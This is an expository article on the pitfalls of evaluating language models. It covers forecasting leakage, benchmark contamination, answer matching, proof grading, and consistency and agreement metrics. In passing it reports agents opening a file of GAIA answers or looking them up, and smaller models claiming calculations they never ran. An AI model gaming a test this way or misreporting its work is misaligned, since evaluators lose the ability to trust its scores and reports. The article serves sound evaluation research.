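Researchers often test forecasting with a *backtest*, which asks a model to forecast events whose outcomes are already known, because waiting for new events can take months. The model may have read about the outcome in training, or it can sometimes work out the answer from the fact that the question is in the test.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows it is being tested in 2025 can deduce that the answer is "no", because a "yes" could not have been confirmed before 2026. In one published dataset, at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early in this way, and in another at least 10% were trivial once the model knew they had resolved by the test date. The remedy is to keep only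 questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by that date.

Questions written from news reports after an event contain other clues to their answers, because the news covers what happened more than what didn't. On one such dataset, Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could predict the yes-or-no answers with over 80% accuracy. One question was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would think to ask beforehand.

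Limiting web searches to earlier dates is unreliable too. Pages can be edited without their dates changing, and search engines rank old pages using what people now find important. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 prominently returned the city's virology institute, which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Many evaluators check a backtest for leakage by comparing a model's accuracy before and after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data is supposed to end. Zhang and Stadie show that this comparison can't separate memorised outcomes from legitimate background knowledge. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after the models' published cutoffs, and split the questions into earlier and later ones. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier questions, the pattern evaluators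 usually take as a sign of leakage. If the published cutoffs are right, the models could not have memorised the outcomes. They probably did better because their background knowledge was more up to date for the earlier questions.

Comparing accuracy before and after a model's training cutoff can also miss the effect of answers the model has already seen. *Test of Time* (2025) found no fall in accuracy after the cutoff on questions that a language model had written from research papers, even though the tested model had trained on the earlier papers. Whether accuracy falls depends heavily on how the questions were made.

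Even partial leakage can distort a score. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a model would give an event a 40% chance without any knowledge of the outcome, and the event happened. Its squared error would be 0.6², or 0.36. If partial recall of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the error falls by three quarters, to 0.09. In general, moving the forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the outcome removes a fraction *w*(2 − *w*) of the squared error.

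The formula implies that remembering outcomes helps most on questions where the model's forecast would otherwise have been badly wrong. To test this, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on the same news-style documents, but removed the outcomes from the documents given to one copy. The benefit of seeing the outcomes grew with the number of documents and was about 13 times larger on the hardest fifth of the questions than on the easiest fifth. On the hardest questions, the benefit was still smaller than the formula predicted.

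An evaluator can measure leakage by comparing the backtest with an outside reference, such as forecasts from a similar model that could not have known the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's backtest with forecasts that two older GPT models had made before the events. GPT-5.5's advantage dropped abruptly at its cutoff, by 0.078 in squared error. Leakage would produce such a drop, but one side of the cutoff had only 60 questions. Similar tests on other models found no significant leakage, but most could have missed an effect smaller than about 0.05 to 0.1.

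Some forecasting records are too short for any such test. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) studied models that read old central-bank statements for signs of coming inflation. It found too few varied outcomes within a year to tell whether a model remembered particular quarters. It also warns against using chance as the baseline, because a model that has never seen the outcome can still predict it fairly well from the previous quarter's inflation.

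### Private, fresh and altered items

Evaluators can reduce exposure by keeping items private, by writing new ones after the model's cutoff or by altering existing ones.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private items | Training on the test itself | Public source material and familiar types of question | Outsiders can't check the items |
| Dated fresh items | Training on the items or on later outcomes | Familiar types of question, wrong cutoff dates | Items expire and need constant replacement |
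| Altered items | Reciting a memorised answer | Memory of the underlying task | Someone has to check every new answer and its difficulty |

Angulo and colleagues list five routes by which answers can reach a model, and keeping the test private closes only one. For example, if experts write a private medical test from published case reports, a model may already have been trained on those reports. A test may also be private only briefly. Financial Touchstone, a test on company reports, stayed offline until its release in late 2025. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), a follow-up study using the same test, warns that a benchmark can become partly contaminated within months and compares models with different training cutoffs as a check.

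Fresh items work best when the evaluator can trust the model's cutoff date. Developers publish cutoffs to tell users when answers may be out of date, not to guarantee that the training data contains no later text. Paleka and colleagues suggest allowing a few months' margin or using only events after the model's release. Forecasting questions about future events can't have memorised answers, but *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that each question expires as soon as it resolves.

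In *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe ArxivRoll. Every six months they generate a new test from recent research papers, use it once in secret and then publish it so that others can check the results. A program writes the items, which keeps the cost down. But the tasks are putting sentences in order, filling gaps and choosing the next passage, which limits what the test can measure.

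Liang and colleagues also treat the gap between a model's public and private scores as a measure of overestimation, but a difference in difficulty between the tests can also produce a gap. A model that scored 80% on public mathematics problems and 40% at ordering sentences from new mathematics papers would appear heavily overestimated even if it had never seen either test. Comparing the gap across models is more informative, because a difference in difficulty affects all of them. A model with a much larger gap than its peers is worth checking for contamination.

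For an existing benchmark, altering the items is often the easiest way to estimate the effect of answers the model has already seen. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 known programming tasks and updates the tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that the success rate of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and that of Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may be because the altered tasks are harder.

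Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing the alterations before seeing any scores, and reporting results on both the original and altered versions with their margins of error. When a model's training data is closed, they accept "unknown" as an answer to whether the model has seen the test. They audited 41 model reports and evaluation papers and found none that addressed all five routes.

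## Rewriting questions so that guessing does not pay

An evaluator can often make an item harder to guess by changing the form of its answer. On the contract test, "yes" is the right answer nine times in ten. The evaluator could instead ask for the first date on which the customer may end the contract, which depends on the start date, the minimum term and the notice period. A program that always prints the same date would get almost every item wrong. But the new question requires a model to calculate with dates as well as find a clause, so a low score could reflect poor arithmetic. The evaluator has to decide whether the claim about the model should cover arithmetic.

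The table compares six ways to rewrite a four-option question.

| Rewritten form | Score from blind guessing | What can still earn an undeserved pass | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten options | 10% | Clues in the options | Writing nine plausible wrong options |
| "None of the above" replaces one option | 25% | Clues, whenever the right option is still listed | Finding the items it would spoil |
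| Many altered versions, all to be answered correctly | Close to 0 | Clues or memories that survive every alteration | About 20 runs per item |
| Free-form answer | Close to 0, unless some answers are common | Memorised answers, a lenient marker | Dropping items that need their options |
| Computed result | Close to 0 | A faulty method that lands near the right number | The model may have to write working code |
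| Written derivation | Close to 0 | A persuasive but invalid argument | Expert marking |

### More options and "none of the above"

Adding options lowers the chance level, but the new options can bring new clues, as happened when MMLU-Pro went from four options to ten. *WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) instead replaces one existing option, chosen at random, with "None of the above". If this removes the correct option, "None of the above" becomes the right answer. Adding "None of the above" without removing an option would achieve little, because it would never be correct and a model could ignore it.

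Replacing the correct answer with "None of the above" does not work for questions that ask for the best of several acceptable answers. Once the best answer is gone, the second best becomes defensible, and "None of the above" is wrong. Elhady and colleagues trained a classifier that finds about 99% of these questions, and left them unchanged. They make up about a fifth of MMLU.

Across several popular benchmarks, 18 open models lost an average of 12.1 points on the rewritten questions. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 74.7% to 54.9%, while a version of it trained to reason at length fell from 60.8% to 53.4%. The gap between them shrank from 14 points to less than 2. Larger models lost about as much as smaller ones. On the MMLU family of tests, letting the models reason before answering reduced the average loss only from 5.6 points to 5.2. Some models that reason well lost about two points or less, but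 GPT-4o lost 3.9.

These losses don't measure how much guessing had inflated the original scores. On a four-option test, "None of the above" is correct for about a quarter of the altered items, so a program that always chooses it scores 25%, the same as a random guesser. A system that recognised every correct option by its wording, and never chose "None of the above", would still score 75%. Some of the loss may also come from a tendency to avoid the new option, which researchers have seen in human examinees. An evaluator can separate these effects by reporting one accuracy for items where "None of the above" is correct and another for the rest.

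### Many versions of one item

*Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* turns each five-option question into 26 versions. It shuffles the options, replaces wrong options with "None of the above", and pairs the right answer with one wrong option at a time. Its strictest score counts a question only if the model answers every version correctly. GPT-4o lost at least 10 points under this rule.

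The paper's main score, *a*(1 − (*a* − *b*)), combines ordinary accuracy *a* with strict accuracy *b* and is more lenient than strict accuracy alone. A random guesser on five-option questions has an *a* of 0.2 and a *b* of almost zero, so it scores about 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. Its strict accuracy is almost zero, so strict accuracy is the better choice if the aim is to remove credit for guessing.

The strict rule can be too harsh. A model that knows the answer but errs at random on 1% of versions gets all 26 right only 77% of the time. Requiring 90% of the versions instead would allow for those errors and still give a random guesser almost no credit. A model that recognises the right option from a clue or from memory can still pass under either threshold, because that option appears in every version.

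### Answer matching

Removing the options altogether removes their clues, but it makes marking harder, since a model can express a correct answer in many ways. *Answer matching* handles this by asking a second model whether the free-form answer means the same as the reference answer. Chandak and colleagues carry it out in four steps:

1. The evaluator keeps only items that have a single correct answer and make sense without their options.
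2. The model under test receives the question alone and writes an answer.
3. The second model, called the matcher, receives the question, the written answer and the reference answer, and decides whether the two answers are equivalent.
4. The evaluator reports the share of answers that match.

The matcher doesn't have to solve the question. A model judge that works without a reference answer does, which makes its task harder.

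Chandak and colleagues first tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the hardest problems in MATH. A rule-based program can compare mathematical expressions reliably, so they used its marks as the ground truth. The table shows how closely each method agreed with those marks, measured by Scott's π, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

| Marking method | Agreement with true marks |
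|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek v3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 judging without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| The tested model judges each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Choosing the option the tested model finds most probable after the question | 0.07 |

In multiple choice, 85% of the errors were false passes, in which the model picked the right option but could not produce the answer unaided. Judging the options separately gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but the two methods often disagreed about which problems the model had solved. Comparing only the averages would have hidden this disagreement.

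A simple program can't mark answers written in ordinary language, so people marked 800 responses from four leading models to questions in MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a selection of the GPQA science questions. The analysis used the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that both markers thought were specific enough and had only one answer. The best matchers, which are models that compare a response with a reference answer, agreed with a person about as well as two people agreed with each other, and the small Qwen3-4B came close. Models that judged responses without a reference answer did worse, and over 80% of the strongest ones' errors were wrong answers marked correct.

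The human graders also compared each response with the reference answer, so their grades show that a matcher can replace a person in making that comparison, but not that the reference answers are right.

Without the options, accuracy on the GPQA-Diamond questions fell by more than 20%, and the best models scored 60%. Blind guessing explains only part of the fall. A model that knew 60% of the answers and guessed among four options on the rest would score 70%, so removing the options would lower its score by only ten points. The options must also have helped models narrow down or check their answers.

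Changing the format also changed the rankings. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B dropped considerably on MMLU-Pro, as did WizardLM 2 and Llama-4 Scout on GPQA-Diamond, while several commercial chat models rose. Rankings stayed stable when Chandak and colleagues changed the matcher. The whole procedure cost no more than multiple choice, because models write longer responses when they see options. They often solve the problem first, then start again if their result isn't one of the options.

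### When the matcher goes wrong

Many multiple-choice questions have a single correct answer only when the options are shown. "Which of these is a mammal?" has thousands of correct answers without the list. When Chandak and colleagues filtered out such questions, they removed more than half of the items, and science and mathematics made up a larger proportion of the rest. To measure the effect of the format, an evaluator therefore has to score the remaining questions both with and without options, as they did. Answer matching also doesn't suit translation, summaries, proofs or programs, which can be correct in too many ways for one reference answer to cover.

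A model might get undeserved credit from the matcher by giving a vague answer or several answers at once. Chandak and colleagues did not test for this. They suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, so that a model looks suspicious if it does well only under answer matching. An easier check, like the simple controls for agents, is to send the matcher stock responses such as "It depends on the conditions" or a list of ten common answers.

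Even finding a model's chosen answer in a long response is error-prone. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic methods with people who read 1,000 multiple-choice responses from eight small models. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement. A model trained to extract answers reached 98.4 when the prompt fixed the answer's format, but 89.7 when the tested models reasoned freely first. Agreement between people fell only from 98.7 to 97.0. Some responses are contradictory, such as those that argue for C but end with "Answer: A", and evaluators have to decide in advance how to mark them.

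### The same problems with options and with code

Evaluators can mark numerical questions by running a program. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models the same 670 atmospheric-science problems both with four answer options to choose from and with none. When there were no options, the model wrote a short program, which the experimenters ran to get the answer.

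The scores with and without answer options differed by 30 to 45 points. Ran and colleagues then corrected the multiple-choice scores for chance and accepted any computed answer within 20% of the reference value, to allow for near misses. Six models still scored 20 to 39 points higher with options than without.

Some of that gap came from defective answer keys. An audit found 19 of the 67 templates behind the problems defective. Removing them left 480 problems and raised the computed scores by 6 to 18 points, but the multiple-choice scores by only 2 to 6. The table shows the three models for which Ran and colleagues could make the full comparison.

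| Model | Options, all 670 | Computed, all 670 | Gap | Options, sound 480 | Computed, sound 480 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 92.7% | 61.9% | 30.8 | 95.3% | 79.8% | 15.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.5% | 53.0% | 20.5 | 81.1% | 69.0% | 12.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 84.1% | 45.8% | 38.3 | 86.7% | 60.0% | 26.7 |

Bad keys therefore accounted for between 30% and 50% of these models' original gaps. If the key is wrong, a model that computes the right value fails without options, but with them it can notice that its value isn't listed, choose the nearest one and pass. The models' responses show them doing this. Choosing the nearest option also lets a model pass when its own calculation was wrong. Evaluators should check the answer key before they convert a multiple-choice test, because the options may have hidden errors in the key.

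The comparison is confounded because only one format requires working code. To measure the effect, Ran and colleagues tested models on a separate set of 436 problems, both with code and with answers in prose. For models that can program, the scores differed by only about three points. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 97.6% with code and 95.6% without. ClimateGPT-13B, a model specialised in climate science, scored 0.8% with code and 3.7% without. Coding difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain the strong models' gaps, but it may explain part of the gap for weak ones. Answer options can also help models legitimately, by showing the expected units or level of detail.

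Questions with computed answers are also easy to alter, because a program can change the numbers and calculate the new correct answer. On the 436-problem set, changing the numbers made almost no difference to accuracy, which suggests that memorised answers had contributed little. However, the evaluator has to run the code rather than rely on a model's report of having run it. Ran and colleagues confirmed ten cases, all from smaller models, in which a model reported a calculation it had never carried out.

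### Answers that are hard to guess

Designers of difficult tests try to prevent lucky answers from the start. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an essay on AI in mathematics, gives a problem writer's account of FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. Each answer had to be a single exact number of at least about 20 digits. A program can mark such answers immediately, which allowed the benchmark to grow to hundreds of problems. By comparison, FirstProof, where people check whole proofs, issues problems in batches of ten.

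A long numerical answer can still be easy to guess if a simple formula or rough argument suggests it. For example, 2⁶⁴ is one of 9 × 10¹⁹ numbers with 20 digits, but it is a natural guess for a problem about counting subsets. A problem writer can check for this by asking several models for a quick answer, without working through the problem, and changing the problem if any of them gets it right.

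*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a test of 2,500 expert questions. About 24% are multiple choice with at least five options, and the rest require a short exact answer. If a model answered a proposed question correctly by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the question's writer to change it, for example by adding options. They accepted an exact-answer question only if several leading models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if the models did worse on average than random guessing.

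Some of the exact answers may still be guessable. One published question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, and someone who guesses a small whole number has a fair chance of being right.

A model that guessed blindly on the multiple-choice questions and skipped the rest could also score up to 4.8% (24% × 1/5). In the original results, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 4.6%. These scores are low partly because the admission rule selected questions that models of the time got wrong. Later models can score a few points higher just because the questions weren't selected against them, and Phan and colleagues warn against treating small changes near zero as progress.

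### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model can also reach an unguessable answer by a faulty method. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls large or intricate answers only a partial defence because nobody checks the argument behind them. Researchers need to grade both the final answer and the full solution to the same problem to find out how much this matters.

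*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) checked the proofs in solutions that had correct final answers to 112 competition problems. Former olympiad contestants and finalists of national selections judged the proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar final-answer accuracy. When a valid proof was also required, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by about 8% and o3's fell by almost 30%, to 59.5%.

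Marking error could explain much of the smaller loss. Two people who judged the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time, so Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that each person misjudges about 5% of proofs. At that rate, they would reject about 5% of proofs even if every proof were valid. The experimenters also let a model try again if its final answer was wrong, so the sample may include some lucky answers to problems the model usually failed. Neither marking error nor these retries come close to explaining the difference between o3 and Gemini.

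*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) also found that larger models gave more correct final answers, but their scores did not improve as steadily when every step had to be valid too. The most common faults were gaps in the logic and general conclusions drawn from a few simple cases. Trying a few easy values is often a good way to find the right constant in an inequality, but it doesn't prove that the inequality always holds.

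More recent models seldom reach a correct answer through a faulty argument, at least in physics. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, examined 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 (16%) contained a false step. In 22 of those, the model later corrected the error, or the error was in a side remark or a figure that didn't affect the result. Only two correct answers depended on a faulty argument. In one of these, the task was to count the values in a spectrum that lie below 14. The solution wrongly treated two of the values as identical, but the count was still correct because both values, about 11.79 and 11.85, are below 14.

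Two in 154 is 1.3%, but a sample this small can't rule out a true rate of about 4%. The markers knew the correct answers, so they may have overlooked subtle errors in solutions that reached the right one. Physics derivations also differ from olympiad proofs, so the result doesn't show that the gap found in 2025 has closed for proofs. The result does suggest that lucky reasoning adds little to strong models' scores on hard questions with exact answers. None of the three models is from the GPT-6 generation, for which the gap could be even smaller.

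Scoring only the final answers no longer distinguishes the best models on some tests. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scores 97% on AIME and HMMT, two school mathematics competitions with numerical answers. Evaluators comparing such models on competition mathematics have to grade their proofs instead.

### Marking the derivation

Expert marking is slow, so evaluators increasingly use models instead. In Dekoninck and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 agreed with human verdicts on 89.3% of proofs, close to the 90.4% agreement between people. Three of the four models that both wrote and judged proofs were worst at judging their own, which is a reason to have each proof marked by a model that didn't write it.

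However, model markers can share a weakness. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that officially took part in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 30 points out of 42, one above the gold medal threshold. The system's internal checker and a separate panel of models both credited its proofs for two problems on which the official graders awarded one point each. Adding more model markers of the same kind would not have caught the mistake.

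Extra information, such as a marking scheme, can make a grader less careful. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a flawed proof that a human grader gave 2 points out of 7. Kimi-K2.5 gave it an average of 1.94 over 16 attempts without a marking scheme, and 7.00 with one. The scheme listed the stages of a correct proof, and the model apparently gave credit for each stage it recognised without checking that it was valid. Stronger graders did not show this effect.

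A reference answer can mislead strong markers too. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight models to look for errors in the physics solutions. Knowing the correct answer helped the models flag solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but the researchers found no sign that it helped with flawed solutions that ended in the right one. When they falsely told seven of the models that a solution's wrong answer was correct, the share of flawed solutions the models flagged fell by 66 percentage points. Markers can be given a wrong reference answer by accident, since 16 of the 99 physics questions the researchers reviewed closely had an incorrect or unphysical one.

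An evaluator can limit the problem by having the marker judge the derivation before it sees the reference answer, then scoring the final answer separately. Experts can check a random sample of the solutions that pass, including some with correct answers. For mathematics, the evaluator can instead require a proof in a formal language such as Lean, so that a program can check every step. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, because a valid proof of an easier statement would also pass.

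## Measuring repeatability and agreement without rewarding sameness

Evaluators often report, alongside accuracy, how well repeated runs of a system agree with each other and how well two markers agree about the same answers. Runs of a system that always fails agree perfectly, as do two markers who pass every answer. Evaluators therefore need to use measures that don't give constant behaviour a high score, or report the usual measures alongside figures that reveal when behaviour is constant.

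### How outcome consistency works

Outcome consistency is the average of (2*p̂* − 1)² over items, where *p̂* is the share of an item's *K* runs that succeed. With five runs, an item scores 1 if the agent succeeds zero or five times, 0.36 if it succeeds once or four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds two or three times.

Rabanser and colleagues used a different formula in their preprint, and readers found a mistake in it. Princeton's *Methodology*, a page written before the correction, gives the score for an item as

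1 − *s*² / (*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)),

with a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and with negative results raised to 0. Here *s*² is the sample variance, which divides the sum of squared deviations by *K* − 1. For pass/fail results that sum is always *Kp̂*(1 − *p̂*), so the ratio is *K*/(*K* − 1) whenever the runs differ at all. With five runs the ratio is 1.25 and the score is −0.25, which becomes 0. If all the runs agree, the variance is 0 and the score is 1. The preprint's measure was therefore simply the share of items on which all *K* runs agreed. An item with four successes and one failure counted the same as an almost even split.

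Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains the repair, which computes the variance by dividing by *K*. The final version of the paper also replaces the denominator with 0.25, the largest variance a pass/fail item can have. The second change was needed because the variance of a pass/fail item depends only on its success rate. With the first change alone, the ratio would have been exactly 1 for every item with mixed results, and all of them would still have scored 0. With both changes, the score is 1 − 4*p̂*(1 − *p̂*), which equals (2*p̂* − 1)².

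The corrected score is smoother, but it still gives 1 to an agent that always fails, and to any agent on items too easy to fail. It also depends on the number of runs, *K*. If an agent's true success rate on an item is *p*, its expected score is (2*p* − 1)² + 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*K*. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but it averages 0.2 with five runs and 0.05 with twenty. An evaluator can remove this bias by replacing a score *C* with (*KC* − 1)/(*K* − 1), which equals the share of pairs of runs that agree, rescaled so that 50% agreement becomes 0 and full agreement stays at 1.

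*Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) also measures consistency from pairs of runs. It averages the similarity between every two outputs that an agent gives to the same prompt or to reworded versions of it. Two identical outputs have a similarity of 1, so an agent that replied to everything with the same sentence would score as perfectly consistent, and the paper's statistical test for inconsistency could never flag it.

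### Why measure it apart from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues keep outcome consistency independent of accuracy so that it can separate steady failures from erratic ones. An agent with 60% accuracy might pass the same 60% of tasks every time, or pass every task three times in five. Its outcome consistency would be 1 in the first case and 0.04 in the second. If an agent always fails the same tasks, developers can find the cause, and users can avoid giving it those tasks. An airline's agent that fails erratically might approve a refund for one customer and refuse it to another in the same position.

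To plan around an agent's failures, though, people need both repeatable results and the ability to recognize new tasks that resemble the ones it fails. Rerunning old tasks doesn't measure that ability. Variation can even help when someone can check the result. An agent that succeeds at a task half the time will succeed at least once in five attempts 97% of the time, while retries don't help an agent that always fails. Rabanser and colleagues accept that some uses, such as brainstorming, call for variety.

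The study ran 15 models five times on each task in GAIA, a test of general assistants, and in the cleaned version of τ-bench. The newest models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Overall reliability combined consistency, robustness and the quality of stated confidence. Accuracy rose noticeably with newer models, but reliability rose much less. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

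Agents tended to be more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them. On Princeton's leaderboard, which covers both benchmarks, similarity in the mix of actions ranges from 0.77 to 0.90, and similarity in their sequence from 0.58 to 0.78. These two measures compare only successful runs, so an agent gets no credit for failing the same way each time. Princeton's methodology page lists no such restriction for the measure of how consistently an agent uses time and money, so an agent that gave up almost immediately on every run could score well on it.

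The test conditions also affect how repeatable a model looks. Rabanser and colleagues set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero where they could. They warn that this may overstate the consistency of agents that need a higher setting. Reasoning models don't offer the setting and ran on their defaults, so some differences between models may come from the settings. Leaked answers can also raise repeatability, because an agent that looks up the answer can succeed every time. Before the final version, Princeton found that agents could open a file containing GAIA's answers or look them up in public copies of the test, and closed both routes.

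### What item difficulty does to the score

The least accurate of the 15 agents on the leaderboard has the fifth-highest outcome consistency. The table compares it with an agent of middling accuracy and the most accurate one.

| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Lowest possible at that accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.36 |

The last column follows from the formula. If an agent's accuracy is *a*, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2*a* − 1)², which is the score it gets if every item has the same success rate. This assumes that both published figures average over the same runs. The weakest agent scores at least 0.44 because it fails so often. An agent that improved from 17% accuracy to 50% could lose consistency without becoming more erratic in any way that matters to a user. That may partly explain why reliability has risen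 more slowly than accuracy. It may also help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which Princeton attributes to larger models having more ways to solve a task.

The effect of difficulty is easiest to see when each run succeeds independently with probability *p*. The chance that all *K* runs agree is *p*^*K* + (1 − *p*)^*K*. The chance that all succeed, which researchers call *pass^k*, is *p*^*K*.

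| True success rate | All five runs succeed (pass^5) | All five runs agree | Expected outcome consistency, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0% | 95% | 0.97 |
| 10% | 0% | 59% | 0.71 |
| 50% | 3% | 6% | 0.20 |
| 90% | 59% | 59% | 0.71 |
| 99% | 95% | 95% | 0.97 |

The agent's runs are independent of each other in every row, and only the difficulty of the item changes. A test made of very easy and very hard items will therefore make almost any agent look consistent.

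Pass^k gives no credit for repeated failure, so it is the better headline figure when users need the agent to succeed every time. But it doesn't separate repeatability from accuracy. An agent that always passes 59% of the items and always fails the rest has a pass^5 of 59%, and so does an agent with a 90% chance of passing each item on each run. Reporting accuracy beside pass^k distinguishes the two agents, because the gap between the scores is zero for the first and 31 points for the second. Flaws in the items also affect pass^k. On the original τ-bench airline tasks, the do-nothing agent scored 38% at every k.

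Evaluators can also report consistency separately for items of middling difficulty, where repeated runs are more likely to differ. They should choose these items by how often *other* agents pass them, for example between 30% and 70% of the time. If they chose items that the tested agent passed two or three times out of five, its score would always be 0.04. GAIA's difficulty levels are a weaker substitute, because a level that is hard for one model may be impossible for another. When Rabanser and colleagues split their results by level, some models were less consistent on the harder tasks and others were more consistent, probably because they failed those tasks every time.

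The simplest and most useful report is a count of how many items the agent passed zero times, once, twice and so on up to *K* times. A reader can use it to calculate accuracy, pass^k and outcome consistency, and to see whether a high consistency score comes from repeated success or repeated failure.

### Agreement between two judges

The same problem arises when two people or two models judge a set of answers. If nearly all the answers are good, two judges will agree on most of them even if they never notice the same faults. Researchers usually correct for this with *Cohen's κ* or *Scott's π*. Both use the formula for a chance-corrected score,

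(*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*),

where *A* is the share of answers on which the judges agree and *E* is the agreement expected by chance.

Cohen's κ and Scott's π differ in how they estimate *E*. Cohen's κ uses each judge's own pass rate. If the judges pass shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the answers, then *E* = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂). Scott's π uses the average of the two pass rates, *p*, for both judges, so *E* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)². The two measures are equal when the pass rates are equal. When one judge is stricter, π is lower. Suppose one judge passes 90 of 100 answers, the other passes 60, and they agree on 64. Then κ is 0.14 and π is 0.04. Scott's π suits judges who are supposed to be interchangeable, because a difference in strictness is then a fault.

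Suppose two judges each pass 95 of 100 answers. They both pass 91 and both fail 1, so they agree on 92, and each fails 4 that the other passes. Expected agreement is 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905, so κ is (0.92 − 0.905)/0.095, or 0.16. Their 92% agreement is barely better than the 90.5% expected if each judge failed five answers at random.

If the second judge says "pass" to everything, raw agreement rises to 95%. Expected agreement is also 95%, so κ is 0. If both judges always say "pass", raw and expected agreement are both 100%, and κ is 0 divided by 0, which the evaluator should report as undefined. Entering it as 1 would give a perfect score to two judges that may not have read the answers, and leaving it out of an average without saying so would hide the failure.

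### When almost every verdict is the same

Many researchers object that κ is too low when one verdict is much more common than the other. Two judges who agree on 92% of answers get a κ of 0.84 if each passes half of all the answers, but only 0.16 if each passes 95%. A reader who saw only the 0.16 might conclude that the judges rarely agree.

A popular alternative is AC1, devised by the statistician Kilem Gwet. It has the same form as κ but sets expected agreement to 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is again the average pass rate. This is small when nearly all verdicts are the same, so AC1 then stays close to raw agreement. Another alternative sets expected agreement to 50% regardless of the pass rates, which gives 2*A* − 1. Outcome consistency, once adjusted for the number of runs, uses the same correction.

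| Two judges, 100 answers | Raw agreement | κ | AC1 | 2*A* − 1 | Agreement on "fail" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each passes 50, agree on 92 | 92% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 92% |
| Each passes 95, agree on 92 | 92% | 0.16 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 20% |
| One passes 95, the other all 100 | 95% | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0% |
| Both pass all 100 | 100% | undefined | 1 | 1 | undefined |

The alternatives avoid the low score in the second row, but they also give high scores to the judges in the last two rows, so they are a poor way to show that a judge can detect bad answers. The last column, which gives the share of both judges' "fail" verdicts that match, shows why κ is so low in the second row. Each judge failed five answers, but the two judges had only one of these in common, so 2 of the 10 "fail" verdicts match. If the judges' job is to find bad answers, a κ of 0.16 is a fair summary. Raw agreement already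 shows how often a user would get a different verdict from a different judge, which is 8% of the time.

A better objection to κ in this example is that it depends on very few answers. If the judges had agreed on two failing answers instead of one, with the same pass rates, κ would have been 0.37, and with three it would have been 0.58. An evaluator should therefore report κ with a confidence interval, the full two-by-two table of verdicts, and agreement on "pass" and "fail" separately. Better still, the evaluator can collect more bad answers, for example by having the judges mark 100 answers that an expert passed and 100 that an expert failed. The resulting κ applies to that balanced sample rather than to the answers the judges would ordinarily see, so the report has to state the proportions of good and bad answers.

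### Applying the correction to repeated runs

An evaluator can treat two runs of a system as two judges and calculate κ between them, using either their marks (right or wrong) or their answers. For the program that says "yes" to every contract, comparing the marks gives a κ of 1, because the marks vary from item to item but are the same in both runs. Comparing the answers gives an undefined κ, because every answer is "yes". The evaluator can therefore use κ to detect constant answers only by comparing the answers.

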